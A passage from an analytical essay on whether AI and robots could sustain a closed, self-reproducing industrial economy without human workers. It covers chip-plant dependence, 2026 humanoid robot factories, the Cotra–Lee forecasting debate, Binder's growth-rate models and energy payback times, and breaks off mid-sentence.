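A calculation by mass understates the importance of chips, because they weigh almost nothing. NASA estimated that 4 kilograms of boron, which gives silicon the right electrical properties, would be enough for at least a ton of chips. The difficulty is in the equipment. A chip plant needs extremely pure silicon, dozens of chemicals, precise optics and clean air, which other plants have to supply. Those plants use pumps, valves and instruments, which themselves contain chips. In closure analysis terms, a chip plant has a high m.

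The lunar study mostly avoided this. Its team suggested that the factory could refine silicon to 99.9999999% purity, but said they had not investigated the processes thoroughly. The study's chip plant, at a few tons, was also meant for the electronics of 1980. A plant for AI processors would be very different, not least because making them depends on unwritten knowledge.

Lithography machines also need chips to run, so making chips requires chips. This isn't a problem while some chips still work, because they can control the machines that make the next ones. But a society that lost its chip plants and used up its spares would have to start again with cruder electronics, roughly as Metzger and colleagues propose for the Moon. It would also have much less intelligence available to direct the work.

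### How small could a closed economy be?

There is still no reliable estimate of the minimum size, and the available figures set only very loose limits. The lower limit is the 100-ton lunar factory, which exists only on paper and may not be closed. The upper limit is the whole of human industry, whose output NASA put at roughly 4 billion tons a year, forty million times the lower figure.

Self-sufficiency would be easier on Earth than on the Moon. Water supplies hydrogen, the scarcest ingredient in the lunar design. Ore deposits contain metals in far higher concentrations than lunar soil does, so the machines would dig less, and nothing would have to be launched. But the best deposits of different metals are far apart, so a closed economy on Earth might stretch over several continents even if its tonnage were small, unless it mined poorer local ores and used more energy to process them.

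The size of a machine society also depends on what its designers will give up. The lunar design cut the number of elements from 84 to 18 and the number of manufacturing techniques from about 300 to a handful. People have never tried to make industry small in this way, because companies can buy a special alloy or an unusual bearing from someone else whenever it saves money. A machine society built for closure could be much smaller than today's economy, though its machines would probably be heavier, slower and less efficient.

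Some equipment can't be scaled down, so a closed economy can be no smaller than its largest indispensable plant and everything needed to supply that plant. For a society that runs on AI, the chip industry probably sets this limit. A thousand robots would need much the same kinds of chip-making equipment as a million, even if most of it stood idle.

To find the real minimum, someone would have to list the parts of an actual chip plant and trace each one back to raw materials, which NASA's team did not do. AI agents could probably do much of this today if suppliers shared their designs. The list would also have to include labour, since human industry passes the closure test only because the people who run it are counted as part of the system.

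## Which work still depends on people

An audit of that labour would start at the quartz mine and end at the data centre. At each step, the auditor would ask who normally runs the equipment, who repairs it, who handles unexpected problems, and who knows things about the work that nobody has written down.

Industry looks most automated in its routine work. Some mines use driverless trucks, and advanced chip plants move wafers on overhead rails with hardly anyone touching them. Based on a rough first look at the supply chain, the people who remain seem to spend much of their time on repairs and unexpected problems.

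| Step | Work machines already do | Work that keeps people there |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Drilling and hauling at some sites | Mending trucks and crushers, clearing blockages, judging unstable ground |
| Silicon and wafers | Running furnaces and saws | Replacing worn linings, adjusting the process when a batch goes wrong |
| Chip plants | Moving and processing wafers | Servicing machines, finding out why more chips than usual are faulty |
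| Power and grid | Balancing supply and demand | Overhauling turbines, rebuilding lines after storms |
| Data centres | Running and monitoring software | Swapping failed parts, repairing pumps and cooling |
| Robot plants | Moving parts, some assembly | Fitting hands, final assembly |

For each job, the auditor should record how many people do it, how long the step would keep running without them, and whether a machine has ever done the job in normal production. The running time shows what would fail first. A chip plant with a year's stock of quartz could keep running through a long stoppage at the mine, but a fault in the grid can stop the plant within seconds. The count must include contractors, visiting technicians and anyone who operates a robot remotely, because a plant with 20 employees may rely on hundreds of people elsewhere.

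Cotra still hopes someone will do this for AI's whole supply chain. Humanoid robot factories are a good place to start, since some of their owners already advertise them as places where robots build robots.

### The robot factories of 2026

The Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that the company claims to have fully achieved robots building robots there. It also claims that the plant can make 10,000 humanoids a year, at one every ten minutes. Those figures imply about 1,670 hours of production a year, or one eight-hour shift on roughly 210 days. A plant without people would have little reason to stop at the end of a shift, though UBTECH may be allowing for maintenance and slow periods.

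Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH's own humanoids unload, stack and carry materials alongside human operators at the Liuzhou plant. For final assembly, the plant uses robot arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator typically supports a heavy part while a person guides it into place, so people probably still do some of the assembly. Every finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests. An auditor would want to know who diagnoses the robots that fail.

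The humanoids are also slow. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to the German think tank MERICS. An earlier model reached about 20% of human efficiency in a 21-day trial at a Zeekr car factory in 2024, the Belt and Road News Network reported. The comparison is crude because the models and perhaps the tasks differ, but it suggests a large improvement in a year and a half.

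XPENG, a Chinese electric car maker, launched a production line for its IRON humanoid four days before the Liuzhou plant opened. The company told Xinhua that machines handle more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes (*XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end*, 2026). By November, its chairman, He Xiaopeng, was calling the assembly line fully automated (Gasgoo, *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2*, 2026). Neither claim means much without a list of the processes, since XPENG decides which ones are core.

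Nearly 10,000 people from XPENG's car division are helping to develop its robot, IRON. Mass production should begin in January 2027, and the first robots will work as guides in shops, so they won't be building other robots yet. XPENG's chairman admits that IRON's hands are at an early stage and that the robot can't work in the rain.

The division of labour is clearest at Agile Robots, a German company with a factory near Munich. Koetsier (2026), in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, describes production lines where robots assemble other robots, while people still build the hands and do the final assembly. Ciupek (2026), in *GTC in Berlin*, also reports that people do the final assembly of the humanoids. The company plans to make up to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027, but the intended customers are universities and corporate research labs, according to Reuters' *Germany's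 Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026). These customers will mostly study the robots rather than use them to run factories.

People also have to teach the robots. Christa (2026), in *Wo hierzulande Roboter Roboter bauen*, visited Agile Robots and concluded that the main bottleneck is training data, more than the AI models. Ciupek's *Data Factories* (2026), an interview with the head of the automation company Unchained Robotics, explains that a person usually still has to demonstrate a task, even when AI helps with the training. If each new job needs a human teacher, even a factory with very few workers depends on people whenever its tasks change.

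Humanoid factories buy many of their parts ready-made. Agile's new humanoid runs on a computer from Nvidia, Ciupek reports. MERICS notes that UBTECH uses components from Texas Instruments, an American chipmaker that has bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots for its own chip plants. Humanoids may therefore soon help make the chips used in humanoids, but only through trade between companies in a human economy. The first and easiest phase in NASA's lunar study was for a robot to build a duplicate of itself from ready-made parts, and the 2026 factories have not yet finished that phase.

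### Gears, factories and workers

Suppliers also limit how many robots the world can make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world made about 570,000 robot arms in the same year. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

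Sales figures for humanoid robots depend heavily on what counts as a humanoid. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 16,123 in the first half of 2026, about as many as Epoch's estimate for the whole world in 2025, but only 921 of them were full-size.

If demand suddenly soared, companies would first need more factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one would take at least six to nine months in China, where ten to twelve is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the West could cut that to between six and ten months.

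The tightest limit is a kind of gear. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer converts this into the slow, strong movement that a joint needs. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers. The fairly basic design that Denain and Rivière use for their estimate includes six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the largest possible number of humanoids is

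3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 a year.

That is about 30 times the output of 2025. The practical limit is lower because other industries need these gears too, and robots with more dexterous hands could need at least three times as many. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If robots became extremely useful at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

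Factories making ten million humanoids a year would need only an estimated 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or one for every 80 to 250 robots produced annually. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, so removing every worker from the robot factories would hardly change the total. Nearly all the others work for the factories' suppliers, for those suppliers' own suppliers, or in mining, power and transport.

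### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon machines could do all these jobs. Cotra thinks there is a better than even chance it will happen within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median forecast is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion cheap robots that are easy to repair.

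Lee's main reason is that physical technology has repeatedly taken longer than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. But lunch delivery has thin profit margins, and the rewards for automating chip production could be much larger.

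One problem he raises is hands. Dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it, because a human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply just the right force. Cotra suspects that weak AI holds robots back more than weak hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Factories already make more than 10,000 a year. She wants to know whether good hands are beyond current engineering or just unprofitable so far, and whether $100 million would be enough to build a great one.

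The 2026 factories fit Lee's view of hands better than Cotra's, but robots may not need good hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision work with simple grippers. A machine society could design its equipment to suit whatever hands it had.

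Robots that keep breaking would be harder to design around. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. Suppose a robot works for h hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes r hours of another robot's time. Repairs then take up r/h of all robot labour. If each repair takes 6 hours, that is 5% when robots break down after 120 hours of work and 50% when they break down after 12. If they break down after 6 hours, they can do nothing except repair each other. Making the spare parts would take additional labour.

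Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend, as forecasters do with solar panels, if everyone agreed the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once manufacturing takes off, but he knows of no similar rule for repairs. The point about repairs seems to be his strongest argument. A robot that wears out in a week may be good enough to demonstrate, and even to sell to a research lab, but a society of such robots would need an enormous repair industry.

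### The last one percent

Lee also expects companies to keep some human workers for ordinary business reasons. A simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and it can do most of a job if somebody brings it the parts. A company might automate 95 to 99% of the work this way, hire a person for the rest, and make good money as it expands without ever becoming independent of people. Lee adds that the last few cases can take a long time to automate. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

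The number of people needed depends on where the remaining work is as well as how much there is. Suppose a machine society had 100,000 mines, plants, substations and data centres, and each needed one person on site at all times. Covering a post around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week, so the society would need 400,000 people, even if they were idle most of the day. But if the sites could wait for help, and each person on duty could cover 100 of them by travelling, 4,000 people would be enough. Cotra's guess of thousands and Lee's of tens of millions therefore depend partly on how often machines get stuck and how long a site can stand idle, both of which an audit could measure.

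Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these scattered tasks at around the same time. AI learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at roughly the same time because developers trained it on a very broad range of material. She thinks physical skills will follow the same pattern. Clara Collier, who interviewed them both, doubted that anyone would bother to automate all the obscure suppliers far up the chain. A robot that could learn any job would largely solve this problem, because no one would have to develop a special machine for each supplier. Lee's argument is much stronger if robots still need separate training for every task.

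### Knowledge nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to get the chip plants going again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular fault, and much of this isn't in any textbook. An AI population that lost those people would face the same problem.

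Cotra has two replies. First, AI systems will have learned this knowledge before anyone disappears, because teaching it to them is profitable. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee wasn't sure that automation would help much. He assumed that machines already do most of the routine work in chip plants, so replacing the staff might save little more than their wages. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that they are hard to build outside Taiwan because expertise is scarce. If he's right, companies have a very good reason to teach that expertise to AI, which supports Cotra's case.

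Her second reply is that sufficiently capable AI could work out the missing knowledge. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Thinking fast would be of limited help, because an advanced chip takes roughly three months to pass through a plant. If the existing processors last five to seven years, the AI would see the results of only 20 to 28 consecutive full production runs before its processors wore out. It might still succeed in that time, because it could test many settings at once and inspect wafers partway through.

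The two of them are partly imagining different situations. Lee removes the experts before anyone has learned from them, while Cotra expects AI to have worked beside them for years. A chip company could find out how much knowledge had been passed on by letting AI run one production line for several months while its engineers stayed away, ready to come back if necessary. (Visiting technicians and telephone calls to suppliers would have to stop as well.)

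Cotra's forecast depends only partly on robots. AI far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research and develop the microscopic self-copying machines she speculates about, bypassing most of today's industry. Lee thinks this might take decades. Robot sales and factory visits provide almost no evidence about whether it will happen, and this possibility is one reason Cotra's odds are higher than the state of the factories alone would justify.

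### Signs to watch for

Better evidence about robots should emerge over the next two or three years. Cotra and Lee agree on several things to watch, and the table adds a few that follow from their arguments.

| What to watch | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid sales | Factories buy them in large numbers for ordinary work | Robotics advances quickly, but few companies want humanoids |
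| Hands | Robots fit the hands on other robots | People still do it |
| Repairs | Robots run for months and mend each other | Robots keep going back to the manufacturer |
| New tasks | Robots learn from a few examples or by practising | Every task needs many human demonstrations |
| Chip plants | AI runs a line for months without the engineers | The engineers have to come back within days |
| People needed | The number falls towards thousands | The number levels off in the millions |

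Lee and Cotra disagree about what specialised robots would show. Lee treats humanoids as the early warning, because a world with excellent specialised robots and few humanoids would probably still have people doing the last 1% of the work. Cotra would count any automation that replaced people in AI's supply chain as a warning. She would make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, while he would make his earlier if the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even if they weren't very good.

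Announcements of new factories are weak evidence for either side. UBTECH's plant may be able to make 10,000 large humanoids a year, but the company sold only 921 full-size ones in the first half of 2026. Repeat orders from factories that have already tried the robots would be stronger evidence, especially if those factories reported how many hours the robots worked between repairs.

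## How fast the machines could multiply

The fewer machines a society has to replace, the more of its newly built ones it can use to grow. If it builds only enough to replace those that wear out, it can survive but not grow. If it builds fewer than that, it shrinks until some essential industry fails, however intelligent its machines are.

### Output, wear and growth

The balance between output, wear and growth is

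(I − A − D)x = gKx.

Here x is the output mix, a list of how much of each good the economy makes in a year. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.) The other terms are:

- Ax, the inputs that production uses up, such as the steel that goes into machines
- Dx, the output that replaces worn-out capital
- Kx, the stock of machines and buildings needed to produce x
- g, the growth rate

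The left side is what remains after covering inputs and replacements. The right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate g.

Take a society with two industries, one making machines and the other making materials. Each machine takes half a unit of materials to build. Each unit of yearly output, of either kind, needs one machine as capital, and 10% of machines wear out each year. Suppose the society has 150 machines. If 100 of them make machines and 50 make materials, they turn out 100 new machines a year and exactly the 50 units of materials these need. Fifteen of the new machines replace worn-out ones and the other 85 are extra, so

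g = 85 / 150 = 0.57 a year.

If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.57, or 1.2 years. Growth depends heavily on how the machines are divided between making machines and making materials. With 120 making machines and only 30 making materials, half of the 120 would stand idle.

If machines last T years on average, the growth rate is

g = 1/1.5 − 1/T.

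This is zero when T is 1.5 years. Below that, the society can't replace its machines as fast as it loses them. With a one-year lifetime, its stock would halve about every two years. A society of robots like Lee's prototype, which need repairs after a few days, could still replace its losses if the repairs used few new parts, but the robots doing the repairs would add to the capital it needed.

John von Neumann worked out the general theory in 1932, sixteen years before his lecture on self-copying machines. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann 1945), the English translation, describes an economy in which goods are used to make one another, often circularly. For any mix of activities, each good has a ratio of the amount produced to the amount used up. The good with the lowest ratio limits growth, because the economy runs short of it first. The economy grows fastest with the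 mix that makes this lowest ratio as high as possible. Von Neumann proved that a maximum growth rate always exists and has only one value. He expected this rate to be positive but could not rule out a shrinking economy, since the available processes might be unproductive.

He assumed that doubling the inputs doubles the output, that the economy reinvests everything beyond its workers' necessities, and that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. The assumption about labour was unrealistic for a human economy, because people take about twenty years to raise and train. A machine society would manufacture its workers like any other product, but limits on natural resources are harder to assume away.

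### An estimate for American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the United States in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the government's 2017 input-output tables, which list what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and official figures on equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. Private industry had about $27 trillion of this capital, and Binder added $7 trillion for the roads, water systems and public power companies it relies on. He then replaced every worker in the model with robots and computers but kept all other production methods the same.

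He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost around the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI processors, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers.

Such a robot, earning $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy would take much longer to double because the factories, mines and power plants behind the robot have to double too, and its price covers only a little of their cost. The table shows how the maximum growth rate falls as Binder adds each cost. "Emergency hours" means running plants around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic breaks for maintenance.

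| Growth rate per year | Current hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Paying for robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and replacing fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would operate between emergency hours and no breaks. Its growth rate before consumption would therefore be 0.59 to 0.95 a year, doubling the economy every nine to fourteen months.

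Delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up machines and materials that could have been used to make more of both. In the two-industry example, a half-year wait before each new machine starts work cuts growth from 0.57 to 0.44 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 1.6 years. Binder's main estimate uses an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since materials go into a building gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years today, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

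The result holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate at emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46, before accounting for delays and mining costs. If machines wore out in proportion to use rather than with age, the rate would fall by only 0.025. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for other rich countries with coarser data, and after he dropped two unreliable results, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. A society that only has to survive needs a growth rate of zero, so these rates leave a comfortable margin.

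In an economy growing this fast, construction would make up about 20% of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1%. The economy would make few consumer goods, since they don't help to build factories.

People would presumably want some of the output. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* shows that in von Neumann's model, if consumption comes out of profits, the growth rate equals the rate of return multiplied by the share of profits saved. If the owners of the two-industry society consumed half of its surplus, growth would halve to 0.28 a year. Binder takes consumption figures from a standard economic model of how people weigh present against future consumption, and gets doubling times of 1.2 to 2.2 years. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months,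 as would the goods going to people.

### Getting there from today's economy

The United States can't start growing at these rates immediately, because it makes too few of the machines that make machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition with a simpler table of 71 sectors. He lets a planner choose where to invest, but holds consumption at its present level so that nobody becomes poorer.

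Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and the economy can redirect resources to them. Utilities are slowest to double, because power plants need a lot of capital and electricity is already a large industry, which leaves less to redirect. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy, since everything needs energy. With emergency hours and no delays, they take 2.4 years to double. With a 50% savings rate and a half-year delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, but the second takes only 2.3 more, because by then most of the new economy is in place. With a 30% savings rate and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

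Dismantling the existing economy for parts would hardly help. Much of its capital is housing, which is little use for building factories, and people are using most of the rest. Even recovering an unrealistically large share of the capital's value would save the planner a few months at most.

Starting small would delay the growth of a robot economy surprisingly little. Binder also worked through a simplified case in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13%, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment more than a hundredfold adds only about seven years because the robot economy does most of its own investing. A government that limited early investment would therefore gain only a little time.

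These timetables begin with robots and AI that can already do every job. Binder's planner also directs the whole economy towards growth from the first day, while real investors would take time to notice the opportunity and agree on where to build. However, companies might already have automated much of industry by the time the last jobs went to machines, which would shorten the transition.

### How growth could speed up

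Rapid growth of this kind, in which automated factories build more automated factories, is called an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers and reorganises the companies they work for.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
3. Microscopic machines build things from very small parts, which is faster because small objects take less time to make.

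A machine society could be self-sufficient only from the second stage onward. Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run companies and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The factor of three looks high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management.

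For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. One starts from the value American manufacturers add in a year, which is roughly half the value of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, this capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Running factories day and night would offset labour costs and construction delays, and better management by AI could cut the time to a year or less.

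The other method calculates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked three times as many hours as a person, and twice as productively, would earn about $240,000 a year, so it would cover its cost in five months. But a robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory, because manufacturers spread that cost over about ten years. A robot population that doubled every year would need new factories much sooner. Correcting for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI engineering might reduce it to about one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a similar calculation as a soft lower bound on growth, since outside investors could fund robots much faster than the robots' earnings could.

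Davidson and Hadshar's estimates agree with Binder's, but this is weaker support than it seems, because Binder was among those who suggested the first method to them and all three estimates assume robots that can do any physical job. Davidson and Hadshar also call their work a rough note. They put the doubling time at around a year in the main text but settle on "a few years" in the appendix.

Growth could then speed up as robots took less effort to make. If the effort halves, the growth rate doubles. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the effort halves. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three take half a year each, the three after that a quarter of a year each, and so on. The doubling time drops below a week before the end of the sixth year and reaches zero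 at the end of it. Since that is impossible, some physical limit must stop the acceleration first, but we can't tell which one from the trend in effort.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to guess at the limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Both animals have brains and can act on what they sense. Bacteria multiply even faster, but may be too simple to build complicated machines. Flies and rats show that complex things can multiply quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have already made, and they don't have to build chip plants. Machines that started from ore might multiply much more slowly.

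A robot economy could grow faster even without better technology. Today's methods suit an economy where workers are expensive and capital is cheap. Robots could do without offices and drivers' cabs, and would have less use for machines that last 30 years. They could also bring back old methods that used more workers and less equipment. If labour is counted as free, the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery. Binder estimates that with such changes a robot economy could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year, doubling every four to eight months.

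This is less solid than the estimate of 0.59 to 0.95. The saving on offices is fairly safe, but the figures for how much cheaper shorter-lived equipment could be are guesses by the AI model Claude, unsupported by measurements. Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Once the doubling time is close to the time it takes to build and start up a factory, more productive machines shorten it very little, and only faster construction makes much difference.

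### Chips, stubborn tasks and customers

Chip production may be the weakest point in these estimates. Data centres account for only about 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so computing costs have little effect. But the official figures for capital cover only about 70 broad industries, and each of the 398 sectors uses the figure for its industry. Chip plants therefore count as typical electronics factories, although they need far more expensive equipment. The estimate of how much computing replaces a worker is also very uncertain. It rests on a guess at the computing power of the human brain, and the highest plausible value is 10,000 times the lowest. Binder tested only a tenfold increase in costs.

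Even a small industry can hold back a large one if nothing can replace its product. By von Neumann's rule, if chip production took three years to double, the number of chips could not double every year for long. More efficient AI, simpler chips, or heavy early investment in chip plants would help. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots mine the materials and then build and run the chip factories. Every step of that loop would have to work. Binder's tables can't show whether one machine, such as a lithography system, would take much longer to multiply than the rest.

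Some economists expect tasks that resist automation to slow growth in much the same way. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They calculate that American business would have missed out on 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated after that year. Better machines help only a little as long as people still do the other essential jobs. In their model of future automation, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but "remarkably slow[ly]" at first. The model automates tasks gradually, so it doesn't contradict Binder's, which starts with every task automated.

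Binder replies that a few missing tasks would matter less than they seem to. If people had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. At 0.59 a year, that would take about five years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general limit for AI research. If machines can do a share α of the tasks and have unlimited computing power, the most that L human workers can achieve with their help is

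L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If tasks can't replace each other at all, σ is 0, and automating 95% of them gives Binder's factor of 20. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a factor of 400.

This works only if people can learn the remaining jobs. If the last task is tuning a chip plant, former truck drivers may not be much help for years. Twentyfold growth also wouldn't make the economy any less dependent on human workers.

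Growth could also be limited by demand. In an economy growing at its maximum rate, the main customers for machines are the builders of other machines. Investors would pay for this because they expected to own more later, and competition would give companies and states another reason to keep building. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary human wants might support three or four doublings. After that, growth would depend on new wants, rivalry, or machines with purposes of their own. A lack of customers could stop a machine economy from growing, but it wouldn't stop one that only had to replace its own parts.

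### Why economists expect much less

Most economists forecast nothing like this. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). His estimate is low because he expects AI to struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. Binder argues that such forecasts amount to predicting that full automation won't happen, a claim about technology rather than economics.

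This describes Acemoglu's forecast well, but a survey suggests it doesn't describe economists in general. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists to suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, robots in this scenario can do every task in autonomous factories. The median economist still expected annual growth of only 3.5% in 2050, a rate that would double the economy in about 20 years. The economists' 80% ranges ran from 1% to 7%. The experts surveyed disagreed about growth mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

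The economists may not have accepted full automation, though. The scenario covers what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. Some economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of chips and energy, the time needed to build power plants and robot factories, and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

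Construction time alone can't explain such low forecasts. In Binder's model, a two-year delay for every structure still leaves growth at almost 0.5 a year, before accounting for higher mining costs and consumption. Slow adoption and political resistance are better explanations, but both would have to last a long time. In the survey's scenario, companies have 20 years, from 2030 to 2050, to start using robots as cheap and reliable as human workers. It seems unlikely that almost all of them would wait that long, unless governments stopped them or the robots turned out less capable than in the scenario.

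Some of the gap may arise because the forecasts measure different things. The economists forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If factories made a thousand times as many machines and the price of a machine fell almost a thousandfold, GDP would rise much less than the number of machines.

One commenter, reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair because the calculation assumes that robots can already fit each other's hands and run a chip plant without its engineers, so it cannot show whether they will learn to. It also does not test closure, since Binder leaves out trade and so treats imported goods as if American factories could make them by their usual methods.

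## Energy, heat and raw materials on Earth

Robots that could do every job would still need power, and building a power station takes energy. A society can't grow faster than its power stations replace the energy used to build them. Nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat, which it has to get rid of. It also has to find enough copper, tin and other scarce elements for its machines.

### The energy test

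The energy payback time of a power source is how long it needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all the energy goes into building more panels, the stock can grow by only a tenth each day. In general,

g ≤ 1 / (energy payback time),

where g is the growth rate from the previous section. With a ten-day payback, the panels can double in about seven days, because each new panel helps to build others as soon as it is working.

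In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies this test to an American economy run by robots. He counts all the energy that goes into a power source, including the energy to make its steel and glass. Today's large solar farms take 1.57 years to generate that much energy, so growth can't exceed 0.64 a year, or one doubling every 13 months. Energy is by far the slowest sector by this measure. The steel industry needs only about three weeks to make the steel required to replace itself.

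The whole solar economy would grow more slowly still, at 0.48 a year, because it must also build everything else. With today's mix of energy sources, which relies heavily on fossil fuels, the same economy could grow at 1.15 a year, but it would emit enormous amounts of carbon dioxide long before the fuel ran out. Binder's earlier estimate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year therefore looks too high for a society that runs entirely on present-day panels. That estimate subtracted less than 0.1 in total for costlier mining and the replacement of fossil fuels.

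A machine society would need much less of its electricity to maintain itself than to grow quickly. Solar panels last about 25 years, so a society that only maintained itself would need 1.57/25, or about 6%, of its electricity to replace them. A society growing at 0.48 a year would use about three quarters of its electricity to build more power supply.

### Panels that last a year

Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors. If the number of panels doubles every few months, this durability is mostly wasted. Binder therefore designed a power system in which every component lasts only a year.

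The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots roll it out across the ground and staple it down. At a sunny site it delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The table shows how long a system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines would take to generate as much energy as it took to make each of its parts.

| Part of the system | Megajoules to build, per watt delivered | Payback time (days) |
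|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Factories that sat beside the panels and worked only in daylight would need no batteries or long power lines, and the payback time would fall to 1.7 days.

The design assumes several technologies that nobody yet uses at this scale:

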